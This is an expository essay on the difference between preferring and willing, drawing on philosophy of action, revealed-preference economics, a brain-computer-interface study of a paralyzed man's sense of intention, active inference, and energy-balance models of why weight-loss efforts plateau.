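# Preference and Volition: Two Meanings of "Wanting" and How to Infer Goals from Behavior

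## The two things "I want" can mean

In the study of human action, a preference is a person's judgment that one imagined state of the world is more desirable than another. A volition is the step by which an intention starts an action, in the simplest case a bodily movement. In everyday English, "want" can refer to either. Someone who says "I want to be thin" prefers a world in which they are thin to the current one. Someone who says "I can move my arm if I want" is referring to the act that starts the arm moving. They can demonstrate this immediately by moving their arm, which isn't possible with being thin.

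The double meaning does little harm in most conversation, but it matters when a person says they want something and then does not bring it about, like a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. Onlookers often conclude that such a person doesn't "really" want it. This inference is unreliable because many things can prevent someone from getting what they prefer. Economists face this problem when they estimate what consumers value, and so do engineers who build software to infer people's goals from their behavior.

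### From preference to outcome

Suppose a woman is on the telephone in a cold room. She would rather the room were warm, which is a preference. She decides to shut the window when the call ends, and so forms an intention, which is a settled commitment to do something now or later. When the call ends, the intention leads her to start moving, and this step is the volition. Crossing the room and shutting the window is the action, and a warm room is the outcome. The chain runs from preference to intention, volition, action and outcome.

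The last link depends on her ability, meaning whether her body, skill and circumstances would let the action, once begun, bring about the state she wants. If the heating is off, she can do everything right and still be cold. The first link depends on her beliefs. She will not form the intention unless she thinks the open window is making the room cold.

A chain like this can stop early. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, points out that an intention leads to no action if something prevents the person from acting, or if she changes her mind or forgets. People also do things intentionally on the spur of the moment, and then the intention and the volition begin together. A visitor who finds a woman wearing a coat in a cold room an hour later cannot tell which link failed, or whether she simply likes the cold.

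### Why a want goes unfulfilled

Five explanations cover most ordinary cases, and they support quite different conclusions about what the person prefers.

A person may be wrong about which acts will get them what they want. People say "that's not what I wanted to say" about their own words. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle describes a man who fires a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and another who gives someone a drink to save their life but kills them. In such cases, the person's preference is what they say it is. The action is evidence of that preference combined with a false belief, and an observer who ignores the belief will conclude that the second man wanted the other person to die.

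A person can also want something and not pursue it because they want something else more. "I want to be thin" usually carries an unspoken *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", and the speaker has not said what they would give up to be thin. Someone can prefer being thin to not being thin if they keep their usual dinners either way, and still prefer keeping the dinners to being thin without them. These preferences are consistent. If the person can't have both, they will keep the dinners and stay the same size, even though they do want to be thin. Their choice shows an observer how they rank thinness against dinner, but it gives no grounds for calling the want insincere.

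Sometimes effort doesn't change a person's body or circumstances. A person may eat half as much for a week, or train hard for months, and look the same. Many people think that anyone can change their body shape within weeks, and that income is mostly outside a person's control. The reverse may be true for a particular individual, who could start extra paid work on Monday but see no change in their waistline by Christmas. In such a case, the effort is evidence that the person wants the outcome, and the lack of results is not evidence against it. An observer who concludes otherwise has overestimated how much the outcome was a matter of choice.

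Compulsion is harder to place. Where behavior is compulsive, or partly so, reading a preference off it is risky, because the person might have behaved the same way under many different rankings. Someone who washes their hands forty times a day does not thereby rank the fortieth wash above an afternoon outdoors. But few ordinary habits are compulsive through and through, and an observer who reaches for this explanation every time will stop learning anything from what people do. (Akrasia, acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best, is a close neighbor, though the akratic person still acts intentionally.)

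The last possibility is that the person expresses a want at one time and acts at another. "I want to eat less" often expresses what the speaker now wants their later self to do, but at dinner that later self may rank the options differently. Economists call this time inconsistency if the ranking changes without new information. Both rankings are real, so anyone who asks what this person wants has to specify when.

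### Wish, choice and will

Long before anyone tried to measure preferences, Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing. A person can wish for things outside their power, such as immortality, which is impossible, or a particular athlete's victory, which they can do nothing about. But they would sound silly if they claimed to have chosen these things. Aristotle also held that we wish for ends and choose the means to them, so people wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make them healthy.

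His account of deliberation connects the two by running the chain backward. A doctor takes the goal of healing for granted and asks what would produce it, then what would produce *that*, until he reaches something he can do himself, which is where he starts acting. A person who reaches an impossible step, such as getting money that isn't available, gives up the search. The account allows him to keep the wish without making any choice to pursue it, which looks a lot like indifference from the outside.

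Aristotle's "choice" is closer to intention than to volition. He allows that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, as do people who act on the spur of the moment. He also saw that people can lose control over an outcome. A man who made himself ill by ignoring his doctors could once have stayed well, but wishing will not cure him now, just as nobody can take back a stone after throwing it. His illness may therefore be evidence of what he preferred years ago, but it is poor evidence of what he prefers today.

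The philosopher John Locke distinguished preference from volition in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, after mistakenly treating them as the same thing in the first edition of 1689. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, he defined the will in that edition as a power to prefer, and preferring as "being pleased more with the one, than the other". On this definition, a man who wills his arm to go up is more pleased with its rising than with its staying put.

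In the second edition of 1694, Locke stopped equating willing with preferring. He observed that a man might prefer flying to walking, but no one would say that he ever *wills* to fly. On the revised account, willing is something like a command that the mind gives to the body or to its own thoughts. People give such commands only where they think they have control, but they can prefer things they don't think they control.

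The second edition also gives cases in which will and desire conflict. In one, someone Locke cannot refuse obliges him to try to persuade a third person to do something. Locke deliberately makes the case while hoping that the listener will resist. In another, a man with gout wants to be rid of the pain in his feet but never wills any remedy, because he fears that removing the pain would drive the illness to a more vital part of his body.

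The gout case is weaker than it seems, because an economist would call it an ordinary trade-off in which one desire outweighs another, with no need for a separate faculty of will. The reluctant persuader is harder to explain this way. A trade-off does account for his decision to speak, since he would rather argue than offend. But his speech aims at a result he would be sorry to see, so an observer who took it as a guide to his hopes would get them backward.

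Locke never fully corrected his use of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* lists passages in the later editions that still equate willing with preferring or with being pleased, so a quotation from Locke on "volition" can refer to either willing or preferring. The word is still ambiguous. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should aim at "coherent extrapolated volition", where "volition" means an idealized preference, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

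Locke is more reliable about ability. He describes a man with palsy who decides to move his legs but cannot, which is a volition without an action. He also imagines a sleeping man whom others carry into a room with somebody he longs to see, and then lock in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke calls the stay voluntary, although the man could not have left.

An observer who sees the man stay in the locked room and concludes that he prefers to stay is right, but his staying is no evidence of that preference. Because the door was locked, he would have stayed even if he had loathed the company. A person's behavior can show what they prefer only if they could have done something else. The man might have hammered on the door if he had loathed the company, though, so the fact that he didn't may be some evidence that he prefers to stay.

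### Trying as the sign of wanting

Hammering on the door is the sort of evidence that matters most to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Anyone who reads this strictly will doubt that people's preferences can differ much from their actions. On that reading, a person who says "I want to be thin" but makes no attempt at it is expressing a wish at most, and may not mean even that.

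Anscombe's sentence is false if taken literally, because people can want something without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. Philosophers who like Anscombe's idea have therefore replaced trying with a disposition to try. In the version Michael Smith defends, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet has that disposition, because she would fetch the mango if it were more convenient.

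This is the best defense of the link between wanting and acting, and it is a good one. It allows for mistakes, because it refers to the action the person *believes* will work. It also allows for competing wants, which may be stronger at the time, and for people who are asleep or prevented from acting. Anyone who separates preference from action can fairly be asked what makes it true that a person wants something, beyond their saying so, and this defense provides an answer.

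Some desires still do not fit, because no action suits them. A person can want pi to be a rational number, or want a committee to decide in their favor regardless of anything they do. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures that feel pleasure and displeasure but cannot act, and argues that they would desire whatever would please them. A person can also be disposed to do something without wanting to. In an example from Dennis Stampe, a tennis player who does not want to double fault believes that serving in a certain way will make her do so, and the belief makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way.

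Defenders of the action-based theory can answer the first group of examples by saying that these are wishes, and that wishes are not true desires. They are entitled to the word. But a wish in this sense ranks one imagined state above another with no route to action, and that is a preference as defined at the start. The reply relabels one half of the distinction and leaves the distinction standing. (Another line of defense holds that the dispositions exist even here, and that moderately reasonable people are just unlikely to act on them.)

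Anscombe seems to have meant something narrower than her sentence suggests on its own. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, reads her as dealing only with desires that lead to or explain an action, and as leaving aside "fruitless yearnings" and fireside talk about what we want out of life. Her own summary of the relevant pages fits this reading, since she says that not every describable state of affairs is something a person can want, in the sense of "wanting" that concerns her. This is close to Aristotle's distinction between choice and wish. On this reading, her sentence describes one kind of wanting and gives no reason to deny the other.

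Anscombe's sign of wanting is still worth keeping because it requires only trying, not success. A dieter who weighs every meal but never loses a pound passes her test. *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis* gives a harder case, a smoker so desperate to stop that he would welcome a brain implant, or even a stroke, if it ended the habit, but who lacks the resolve to act. By the plain version of the test, he does not want to quit, which seems wrong. The dispositional version does better because he would say yes to a surgeon who offered the implant, and saying yes is an action.

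The smoker example suggests testing a stated want by asking whether the person would accept the result if it took no effort or discomfort. This separates people with a real preference from people who were just making conversation. But a compulsive smoker and one who is unwilling to go through weeks of withdrawal would both pass the test, since both would take the implant.

Anscombe also argues that it is a mistake to identify the "real" intention, or act of will, with an inner event that starts the body moving. Her main example is a man who works a pump handle. By moving his arm he pumps water into a house's supply, and because somebody has poisoned the water, he also poisons the people inside. If he knows about the poison and pumps in order to kill them, he cannot make the killing unintentional by telling himself that he is only earning his wages. For Anscombe, the intention lies in the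 structure of the whole action, in which he does each thing in order to do the next, and an agent can't add it from outside by a private mental act.

Most philosophers have not accepted Anscombe's view. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reports that the standard view still treats an intention as a mental state distinct from the behavior it governs, and he thinks her argument alone should not have convinced them otherwise. Anscombe reasons that if an intention were a separate ingredient, a person could combine it with any behavior, so chopping vegetables might count as commuting to work. The obvious answer is that a mental state meant to direct an action has to fit that action closely, so it can't be combined with just any behavior.

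The chain does not depend on whether Anscombe is right. A reader who agrees with her can stop treating the links as separate inner events and use them as questions about a failed attempt: whether the person had settled on doing it, whether they began, and whether it would have worked.

### Preference as choice

Economists have tied preference to behavior more tightly than Anscombe did. On the revealed-preference approach, a person's choices show what they prefer. Many economists add that people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer, and combine the two claims to infer a person's welfare from what the person buys. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, calls this the received view in welfare economics, the branch of economics that advises on policies affecting people's well-being.

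The best argument for the approach is that anyone can record a person's choices, but nobody can observe the ranking inside that person's head. Economists can use these records to make robust predictions about how a new policy or a change in a market will affect people. People can also say "I want to be thin" without giving anything up, whereas turning down dessert means going without it. Fanciullo accepts that the approach has a predictive advantage, but suspects that this may be the only reason to hold the view.

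He first objects that people sometimes act purely from duty and do what they would rather not do. They also sometimes prefer things that leave them worse off, as when someone chooses to accept a harm so that another person escapes it. An economist who accepts both steps has to say that this person's welfare went up.

Fanciullo illustrates the source of the trouble with an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but drank water because of the promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Both descriptions are natural English, and Fanciullo concludes that "prefer" has two senses. A *genuine* preference reflects only what attracts or repels a person in its own right. A *behavioral* preference reflects everything that moves the person to act, including promises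 and duties. People who dread the dentist but go anyway have a behavioral desire to go and a genuine desire to stay home.

Distinguishing the two senses resolves much of the dispute over revealed preference. Choices are a good guide to behavioral preferences, almost by definition. They are a much less reliable guide to genuine preferences, which people are often reporting when they say "I want." Jill can truthfully say that she wants wine while holding the glass of water she chose.

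Some economists have tried to repair the theory by looking for *latent* preferences, the ones a person would act on if perfectly rational. This allows for miscalculation, false beliefs and weakness of will. But people are far from perfectly rational, so it is unclear how anyone could discover their latent preferences. Fanciullo raises a deeper worry, that a perfectly rational version of a person might have quite different interests, so satisfying that version's preferences could leave the actual person indifferent or even upset. Engineers face a similar difficulty with inverse planning, in which software infers a person's values from their behavior, based on an assumption about how the person turns values into behavior. They too must decide which departures from the ideal to count as errors.

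A preference compares at least two things, but a person can want one thing without ranking it against anything else. In another of Fanciullo's examples, a traveler wants a glass of cold water and also wants to catch a flight later in the day. As long as the two do not conflict, the traveler may have no preference between them. A preference forms when the traveler learns that fetching the water would mean missing the plane. People may never have had to weigh much of what they say they want against anything else, so an observer who asks how such a want ranks may be asking about an order that does not exist yet.

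## Moving a hand: intention, action and effect in a paralyzed man

When a healthy person closes their hand, the volition and the movement occur so close together that they are hard to study separately. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying a paralyzed man in whom signals from the brain could no longer reach the hand.

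The man was 27 and had injured his spinal cord eight years earlier, which left him unable to move his hands. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last part of the cortex on the route from brain to muscles. A program called a decoder read the signals and estimated, moment by moment, whether he was trying to close his hand. When the decoder's score crossed a threshold, an electrode sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles and the hand closed. He had practiced with the system for more than five years. When the researchers asked him to close his hand, he succeeded 89% of the time, and the hand never opened instead.

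In the experiment, he held a ball and chose when to squeeze it. A tone sounded 300 milliseconds after he began to squeeze. Because a machine connected his intention to the squeeze and the squeeze to the tone, the researchers could remove steps from this sequence.

In this study, "intention" means the feeling of starting to want to move, which is closer to a volition than to a settled commitment. The man had made that commitment earlier, when he agreed to squeeze the ball whenever he felt like it.

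### Taking out one link at a time

To remove the intention, the researchers told him not to imagine moving and closed his hand with the sleeve at a random moment. To remove the action, they let him intend to move as usual but disabled the sleeve, so the decoder registered his attempt and the tone played while his hand stayed still. To remove the effect, they let his hand close without playing the tone.

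Throughout, he watched a dot travel around a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each trial he said where the dot had been when he first intended to move, when his hand moved, or when the tone sounded. He knew in advance which of these he would report, and he did 50 trials of each kind over 12 sessions.

| What happened in the trial | When he placed the intention | When he placed the movement |
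|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | 597 ms early | 526 ms early |
| Movement and tone, no intention | – | 355 ms early |
| Intention and tone, no movement | 796 ms early | – |

The times in the table count back from the moment the hand began to close, or would have begun to close if the sleeve had been working. He placed even the movement about half a second too early, so the differences between conditions matter more than the raw numbers. With the chain intact, he placed the intention 71 ms before the movement and the tone 314 ms after it, close to the true gap of 300 ms. Compared with that condition, he placed the movement 171 ms later when the sleeve closed his hand without his intending it, and the intention 199 ms earlier when he intended to squeeze but the hand stayed still. Removing the tone did not significantly change either report.

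Noel and colleagues conclude that people perceive an intention and the action it produces as closer together in time than they really are. Psychologists already knew of a similar compression between an action and its effect, but they could not test for it between intention and action as long as the two always occurred together.

The more basic result is that the man could answer the question even when his hand had not moved. An observer who inferred from the still hand that he hadn't tried to squeeze the ball would have been wrong. In the trials where the sleeve closed his hand by itself, the same observer would have seen an ordinary squeeze and wrongly inferred volition.

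William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "the only direct outward effects of our will are bodily movements." In the trials with the sleeve disabled, the man set off a tone by willing, without moving his hand. James was right about the human body on its own, but engineers can now build devices that give the will other direct outward effects.

### What the neurons did

Neurons in the man's motor cortex responded even when he intended to move and nothing happened. Their average firing rate, pooled across the electrodes, peaked at about 5 to 8 spikes per second, roughly 340 ms before the movement would have started. When the sleeve moved his hand without his intending it, the rate peaked at about 20 spikes per second, about 370 ms after the movement began. The tone produced no response.

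In the trials without movement, the firing rate began to rise on average 14 ms after the moment when the man said he had intended to move. The match between the feeling and the firing is precise only to about a tenth of a second. When the researchers shifted his individual reports by random amounts, the response persisted until the shifts reached about 120 ms in either direction.

The pattern is less clear in the decoder's score, which combines the signals from all the electrodes. The score separated intended from unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand closed, well before the man reported any intention. With the sleeve disabled, it rose to the threshold as usual but fell early, about 100 ms after the movement should have begun, presumably because there was no sensory feedback from movement.

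The researchers also looked at 66 single neurons recorded on the first day. In eight of them, the number of spikes in the second before movement tracked how early or late he placed his intention. Only one tracked his reports of the movement, and none tracked his reports of the tone. Chance would produce about three such neurons per comparison at the statistical threshold they used, so eight is only suggestive.

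This evidence suggests that a volition builds up over time rather than occurring as a single event, and that the person feels it only toward the end. Earlier recordings by Fried and colleagues also suggest this, because neurons in frontal areas that feed the motor cortex changed their firing 0.7 to 1.5 seconds before people reported an intention to move.

### How far to trust one man and a clock

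These results all come from one man, and years of paralysis and practice with the decoder may have changed how he experiences his movements. The neural findings are correlations and come only from the motor cortex, where doctors had placed the electrodes for clinical reasons.

In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed part of the clock data. They also found that the man judged intended movements to happen earlier than unintended ones, but by 114 ms instead of 171 ms. They then tested healthy volunteers using scalp electrodes. Those volunteers rated their sense of control over a movement but did not time their intentions, so the follow-up doesn't show whether other people would give similar clock reports.

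The clock reports are hard to make. A person has to notice when something without a clear beginning starts, note the position of a moving dot, and remember it for a few seconds. The man's reports of intention had a standard error of 37 ms, compared with 21 ms for movement. The two figures behind the 199 ms shift have larger standard errors, 79 and 129 ms.

It is also unclear whether the decoder detects attempted or imagined movements. In one passage, the article describes the man as training it by *attempting* hand movements, and in another by *imagining* them. These are different, since a person can picture a closed fist without trying to make one. The best reason to think he was trying is that he had used the same mental act for years to close his real hand.

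I would not put much weight on the figure of 71 ms.

The conclusion that trying is separate from moving is much safer, because it requires only that he tried to move his hand on some of the trials in which it stayed still.

### Trying without noticing the failure

Doctors had described a similar separation long before anyone could record from single neurons. James quotes the physician Strümpell on a boy whose only working senses were his right eye and left ear. With his eyes shut, the boy could raise his arm when told to and hold it up. After a minute or two the arm sank without his knowing, and he insisted he could still keep it up. When someone held his fingers still, he believed he was opening and closing his hand. Another doctor reported a patient who, when stopped from making a movement, supposed the limb had gone where he intended.

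These patients were wrong about whether they had moved, but it is hard to deny that they had tried. If asked, they would have sincerely but falsely reported moving, and to someone watching the hand they would have seemed to do nothing. Trying and moving are less completely separated here than in the experiment with the sleeve, because the boy's muscles may well have tightened against the grip. The reports are also brief clinical notes, which James used for a different purpose, to show that people need sensations to guide a movement through its stages.

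James made his own distinction between wishing and willing, based on what a person believes about their ability. Someone who desires something merely wishes for it if they sense that they can't attain it, but wills it if they believe it is in their power. By this definition, the boy with the held fingers willed the movement, even though his hand could not move.

James also thought that a simple volition requires only an idea of how the movement will feel, and the movement then follows. He rejected the theory of Wundt and others that people also feel the energy going out to their muscles. With practice, even the idea of the movement drops out, and a marksman thinks only of the target. If James is right, people should find it difficult to notice their volitions, let alone count them.

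### Is the volition itself voluntary?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), thought there were no volitions to count. According to the doctrine he was attacking, I think of some state of affairs and wish for it, but thinking and wishing are, in Ryle's word, "unexecutive", so a further mental act, the volition, has to set my muscles going. This doctrine is close to the distinction between preference and volition, so the distinction has to survive his objections.

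The most famous of these is a regress. Suppose a man pulls a trigger, and the act is voluntary because a volition caused it. Ryle asks whether that volition was voluntary. If the man could not help willing to pull the trigger, it seems absurd to call the pull voluntary. If the volition was voluntary, then an earlier volition must have caused it, and another before that, without end. A defender might say that the word "voluntary" doesn't apply to volitions. Ryle answers that words like "virtuous" and "wicked" would then not apply to them either, which would be a problem for moralists who trace the goodness or badness of an act to the will behind it.

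Ryle also complained that nobody ever reports a volition. He asked whether a boy diving from a high board has the volition when he sets foot on the ladder, when he takes a deep breath, or just before he springs. The clock experiment partly answers this, since the paralyzed man did give times, and his neurons became active near those times. Ryle could reply that the researchers supplied both the question and the clock, and that he would expect the scatter in the answers.

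Another of his arguments is weaker. He claimed that believers in volitions can't allow a volition to fail, because they would then need a further executive act to explain why other volitions succeed. But in the experiment, success depended on whether the sleeve was working, so ability explains the difference without another mental act.

Later philosophers attempted to rescue volitions by starting from trying. *Trying and Mental Causation* presents this as a way around Ryle's mockery, since people rarely talk about their volitions but talk about trying all the time. Jennifer Hornsby and Brian O'Shaughnessy point out that someone can try to move without moving. They argue that trying and moving must therefore be different events, and that trying must include something inner. Timothy Cleveland calls these arguments "new-wave volitionism."

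Cleveland disagrees in the dissertation *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), which identifies physical tryings with the agent's physical movements and so makes volitions unnecessary. This works well for a person who strains to lift a heavy box, but it is much harder to apply to the man with the disabled sleeve, whose hand made no movement that could be the trying.

Even if trying is a separate event, Ryle could ask whether the trying was voluntary, so the regress continues. Hugh McCann and E. J. Lowe stop it by treating the volition itself as the basic action. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *The Works of Agency*, McCann argues that willing is a kind of thought and that a regress arises only if we take overt movements or exertions as basic. In Lowe's *Personal Agency*, volitions are spontaneous exercises of the will that a person does not perform by doing something else first.

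Ryle would ask why the volition should come first. If something has to, we could say of the trigger-pull simply that "he did it" and stop there. The paralyzed man gives defenders of volitions a reason to start one step earlier, because he did something even when his hand didn't move. Lowe's claim that this something is a free and spontaneous act goes much further, and the experiment doesn't support it.

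The distinction between preference and volition requires a weaker claim than the ones in dispute. Ryle's regress is an objection to the theory that volitions are what make actions voluntary. If a volition is only the step by which an intention starts an action, that step doesn't need another volition to start it. Ryle accepted that a person can resolve to get out of bed and still backslide, so he never denied that someone can want to do something and not do it.

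### Commands as predictions

A more recent challenge comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory developed mainly by Karl Friston. It treats the brain as an organ that predicts its own sensations. When a prediction and a sensation differ, the brain can revise the prediction or move the body until the sensation fits. To close a hand, the brain predicts the feeling of a closed hand, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensation matches. The theory treats preferences as predictions too. An agent that prefers warm rooms in some sense expects to be in them, and acts to make the expectation come true.

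James came close to the first part of this when he wrote that "a willed movement is a movement preceded by an idea of itself." The theory could also explain his patients' experiences. The boy believed his hand was moving because his brain predicted it and no sensation contradicted the prediction. But he could also raise his arm with his eyes shut. Without sensation, a reflex that works by correcting the arm's felt position should have had nothing to correct. Perhaps his spinal reflexes still received signals he wasn't aware of, but we can't tell from the old notes.

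If preferences and motor commands are both predictions, the distinction between preference and volition may seem to disappear. The mathematics of the theory suggests otherwise. In a common version, an agent's preferences are a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, P(o), which gives a high probability to the outcomes it likes. For each plan π, the agent also works out Q(o|π), the outcomes it expects if it follows that plan. It then scores the plan:

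G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + ambiguity

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second measures how uninformative the agent expects its observations to be. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the paralyzed man's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to a closed hand and 0.1 to an open one. With the sleeve working, an attempt succeeds about nine times in ten, so Q matches P and the divergence is zero. With the sleeve disabled, he can be sure the hand will stay open, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, even though his preferences are the same. If the theory merged his preferences with his expectations, the divergence would always be zero, and he would have no basis for choosing between plans.

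The motor command is a further prediction, about what the agent should sense from moment to moment once it has settled on a plan. Reflexes can fulfill this prediction directly, but no reflex can warm a room, so a preference for warmth has to work through many predictions about arms and legs. Active inference treats volitions and preferences as the same kind of mental state, but they still do different things. An observer who accepts the theory still needs to know whether the sleeve was working before concluding anything from a still hand.

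## Losing weight: a goal that depends on appetite and metabolism

The paralyzed man knew within a second whether his attempt to squeeze the ball had worked, but someone who wants to be thinner may wait a year for the result and has to make thousands of small decisions about food in the meantime. *Attempts to Lose Weight Among Adults in the United States, 2013–2016* (Martin, Herrick and colleagues, 2018) reports that 49.1% of American adults had tried to lose weight in the previous 12 months, including 56.4% of women and 41.7% of men. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the share rose from 43.3% in 2007–2008 to 49.3% in 2015–2016. People regain at least some of the weight after most attempts, according to *A Digital Toolkit for Weight Loss Maintenance in European Adults (NoHoW)*, a trial from 2026.

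Whether we can infer what people want from those failures depends partly on how quickly a body can change. In a 2011 online argument, one person said that anyone who eats less and exercises more will see results in days to weeks. The other replied that antibiotics had spoiled her appetite, and that she had eaten about half as much as usual for a week but looked the same. She added that months of jujitsu twice a week had made no visible difference.

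A person who wants to be thinner will become thinner only if they decide to eat less, they keep eating less day after day, and their body responds. During the week on antibiotics, the woman ate less without deciding to. If her body still looked the same, a lack of resolve can't be the reason.

### A cut of 250 calories a day

For decades, doctors and magazines relied on the rule that a person loses a pound for every 3,500 kilocalories (kcal) they cut. The rule fails over long periods because it predicts that weight loss never slows. By this rule, someone who permanently eats 250 kcal a day less than before would lose 26 pounds (11.8 kg) in a year and 78 pounds (35.4 kg) in three, and someone who started at 75 kg would weigh nothing after a little over six years.

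While at the US National Institutes of Health, the physicist Kevin Hall developed a model without this defect. It appears in Hall, Sacks and Chandramohan (2011), in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, and for modest changes it comes down to one equation:

ρ × (rate of weight change) = (1 − β) × ΔI − ε × ΔW

Here ΔI is the change in what the person eats each day, and ΔW is the change in their weight so far. The constant ρ is the energy in a kilogram of lost weight, β is the share of the cut that the body quickly offsets, and ε is how much less energy the body uses per day for each kilogram it has lost.

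The paper's constants give values for ρ, β and ε. A kilogram of fat holds 39.5 megajoules and a kilogram of lean tissue 7.6. In a person with 30 kg of body fat, about three quarters of the lost weight is fat, so ρ is roughly 7,700 kcal per kilogram. β is 0.24, because eating less reduces the energy used for digestion (0.10) and the body also uses less energy in other ways (0.14). For a sedentary person, ε is about 15 kcal a day per kilogram, because a smaller body needs less energy to maintain and move.

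So a daily cut of 250 kcal soon becomes a shortfall of 190. Each kilogram lost reduces the shortfall by another 15 kcal, until it reaches zero at a loss of 12.6 kg. The person loses half of that in 351 days. They have lost 6.4 kg after one year, a little over half of what the old rule predicts, and 11.1 kg after three. These results are close to the shortcut that Hall's institute published with the model. Medical Xpress' *NIH research model predicts weight with varying diet, exercise changes* (2011) reproduces it: each 10 kcal cut from the daily diet leads to the loss of one pound, half of it in the first year and nearly all of it by the third.

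The old rule is nearly right about the energy in a pound, which is almost exactly 3,500 kcal at 7,700 kcal per kilogram. But it wrongly assumes that a daily cut of 250 kcal remains a daily shortfall of 250 kcal. *A Narrative Review of Weight Management Strategies*, from April 2026, still makes this mistake. It predicts a steady loss of 0.5 to 1 kg a week from a deficit of 400 to 500 kcal a day, which is more than even the old rule would give.

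People also respond differently to the same cut. With the same constants, a person who starts with 15 kg of fat eventually loses about 10.5 kg and takes eight months to lose half of that, while a person who starts with 50 kg eventually loses 14 kg but takes 14 months to lose half. An observer who weighed them both after a year would learn very little about which had been more determined.

### Appetite

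The calculation so far assumes that the person eats 250 kcal less every day for years. Weight loss makes this harder because it increases appetite.

It is difficult to measure how much weight loss increases appetite, because dieters know they are dieting. *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* avoided this problem by studying patients on canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Patients on it lose calories, and therefore weight, without noticing the deficit. The researchers followed 153 of them for a year and used their changes in weight to estimate how much they ate. For every kilogram they lost, the patients ate about 100 kcal a day more than before the trial. This increase in eating was more than three times as large as the fall in energy use, and the 89 people on a placebo did not show it. It slowed the patients' weight loss after about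 six months, according to NIDDK, the institute where Hall then worked.

Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, adds this response to the model:

ΔI = −P − k × ΔW

P is the strength of whatever lowers intake, which for a dieter is effort. The constant k is the strength of the appetite response, which Hall estimates at 95 kcal a day per kilogram of weight change. Because ΔW is negative when weight falls, the second term then raises intake.

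Suppose a dieter eats 250 kcal less on the first day and keeps up the same effort from then on. Hall estimates that energy use falls by about 25 kcal a day per kilogram lost, which is higher than the 15 above partly because it includes the body's quick energy savings. Each lost kilogram then reduces the daily deficit by 95 + 25 = 120 kcal, so the dieter stops losing weight after 250/120, or about 2.1 kg.

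| Assumption | Lost after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, 3,500 kcal per pound | 11.8 kg | 35.5 kg | no limit |
| Intake stays 250 kcal below its old level | 6.4 kg | 11.1 kg | 12.6 kg |
| Effort stays constant and appetite rises | 2.1 kg | 2.1 kg | 2.1 kg |

By then the dieter is eating only about 50 kcal a day less than before the diet, but is still trying just as hard as on the first day. Someone who watched every meal would conclude that the dieter had more or less given up. So even the second step, what a person eats from day to day, is a poor measure of how hard they are trying.

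Hall's fit to CALERIE, a two-year trial of calorie restriction, shows the same thing on a larger scale. The participants' weight followed the model's curve for a constant effort of 830 kcal a day and leveled off within 12 months. The arithmetic above implies that by then they were eating only about 200 kcal a day less than at the start.

Nobody measured effort in CALERIE. Hall chose P and k to fit the weights, and a dieter with a steady appetite and fading effort could produce much the same curve. The canagliflozin trial is the best reason to prefer Hall's reading, because those patients were making no effort that could fade, and their intake rose anyway. But Hall also notes that his model predicts no regain while P and k stay fixed. When people regain weight, something else must have changed, and their effort is one candidate.

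### Days, weeks or years

We can now roughly settle the 2011 argument. Suppose the woman on antibiotics normally ate 2,000 kcal a day and ate 1,000 for a week. With a deficit of 7,000 kcal, she would have lost at most 0.9 kg of fat and lean tissue. She would also have lost some water. The body stores about 500 grams of glycogen, a carbohydrate, and each gram holds 2.7 grams of water. In the model of Hall and colleagues, a person who halves their carbohydrate intake loses about 30% of this store, or another half a kilogram including the water. Her scales might well have shown the loss, but a kilogram or so spread over a whole body is hard to see in a mirror, and the water comes back with the next few normal meals.

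Suppose that her two hard jujitsu sessions a week burned 1,000 kcal in total. If her appetite had stayed the same, she would have lost about 1.5 kg in three months. If it rose as it did in the canagliflozin patients, she would have lost about 0.9 kg in that time, and never much more than 1.2 kg however long she continued. Any muscle she gained would make the drop on the scale smaller still.

She was therefore right about her own body, and her experience was probably ordinary. Her explanation, that only people with certain metabolisms get quick results, is less convincing. Metabolisms differ, but on these figures hardly anyone could visibly change shape by eating half portions for a week. The person who promised results in days to weeks was right only about the number on the scales.

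Some researchers would object to using the model at all. *A numerical and analytical evaluation of the consistency of the energy balance model*, published in July 2026, reanalyzed data from volunteers whom Hall's team had studied in a closed ward, and found that a person's measured energy deficit only weakly predicted how much weight they lost. *Nitrogen Homeostasis Reveals an Internal Inconsistency*, from October, discusses a group on a low-carbohydrate diet who lost 2.81 kg in 14 days, although by the ward's measurements they were taking in slightly more energy than they used.

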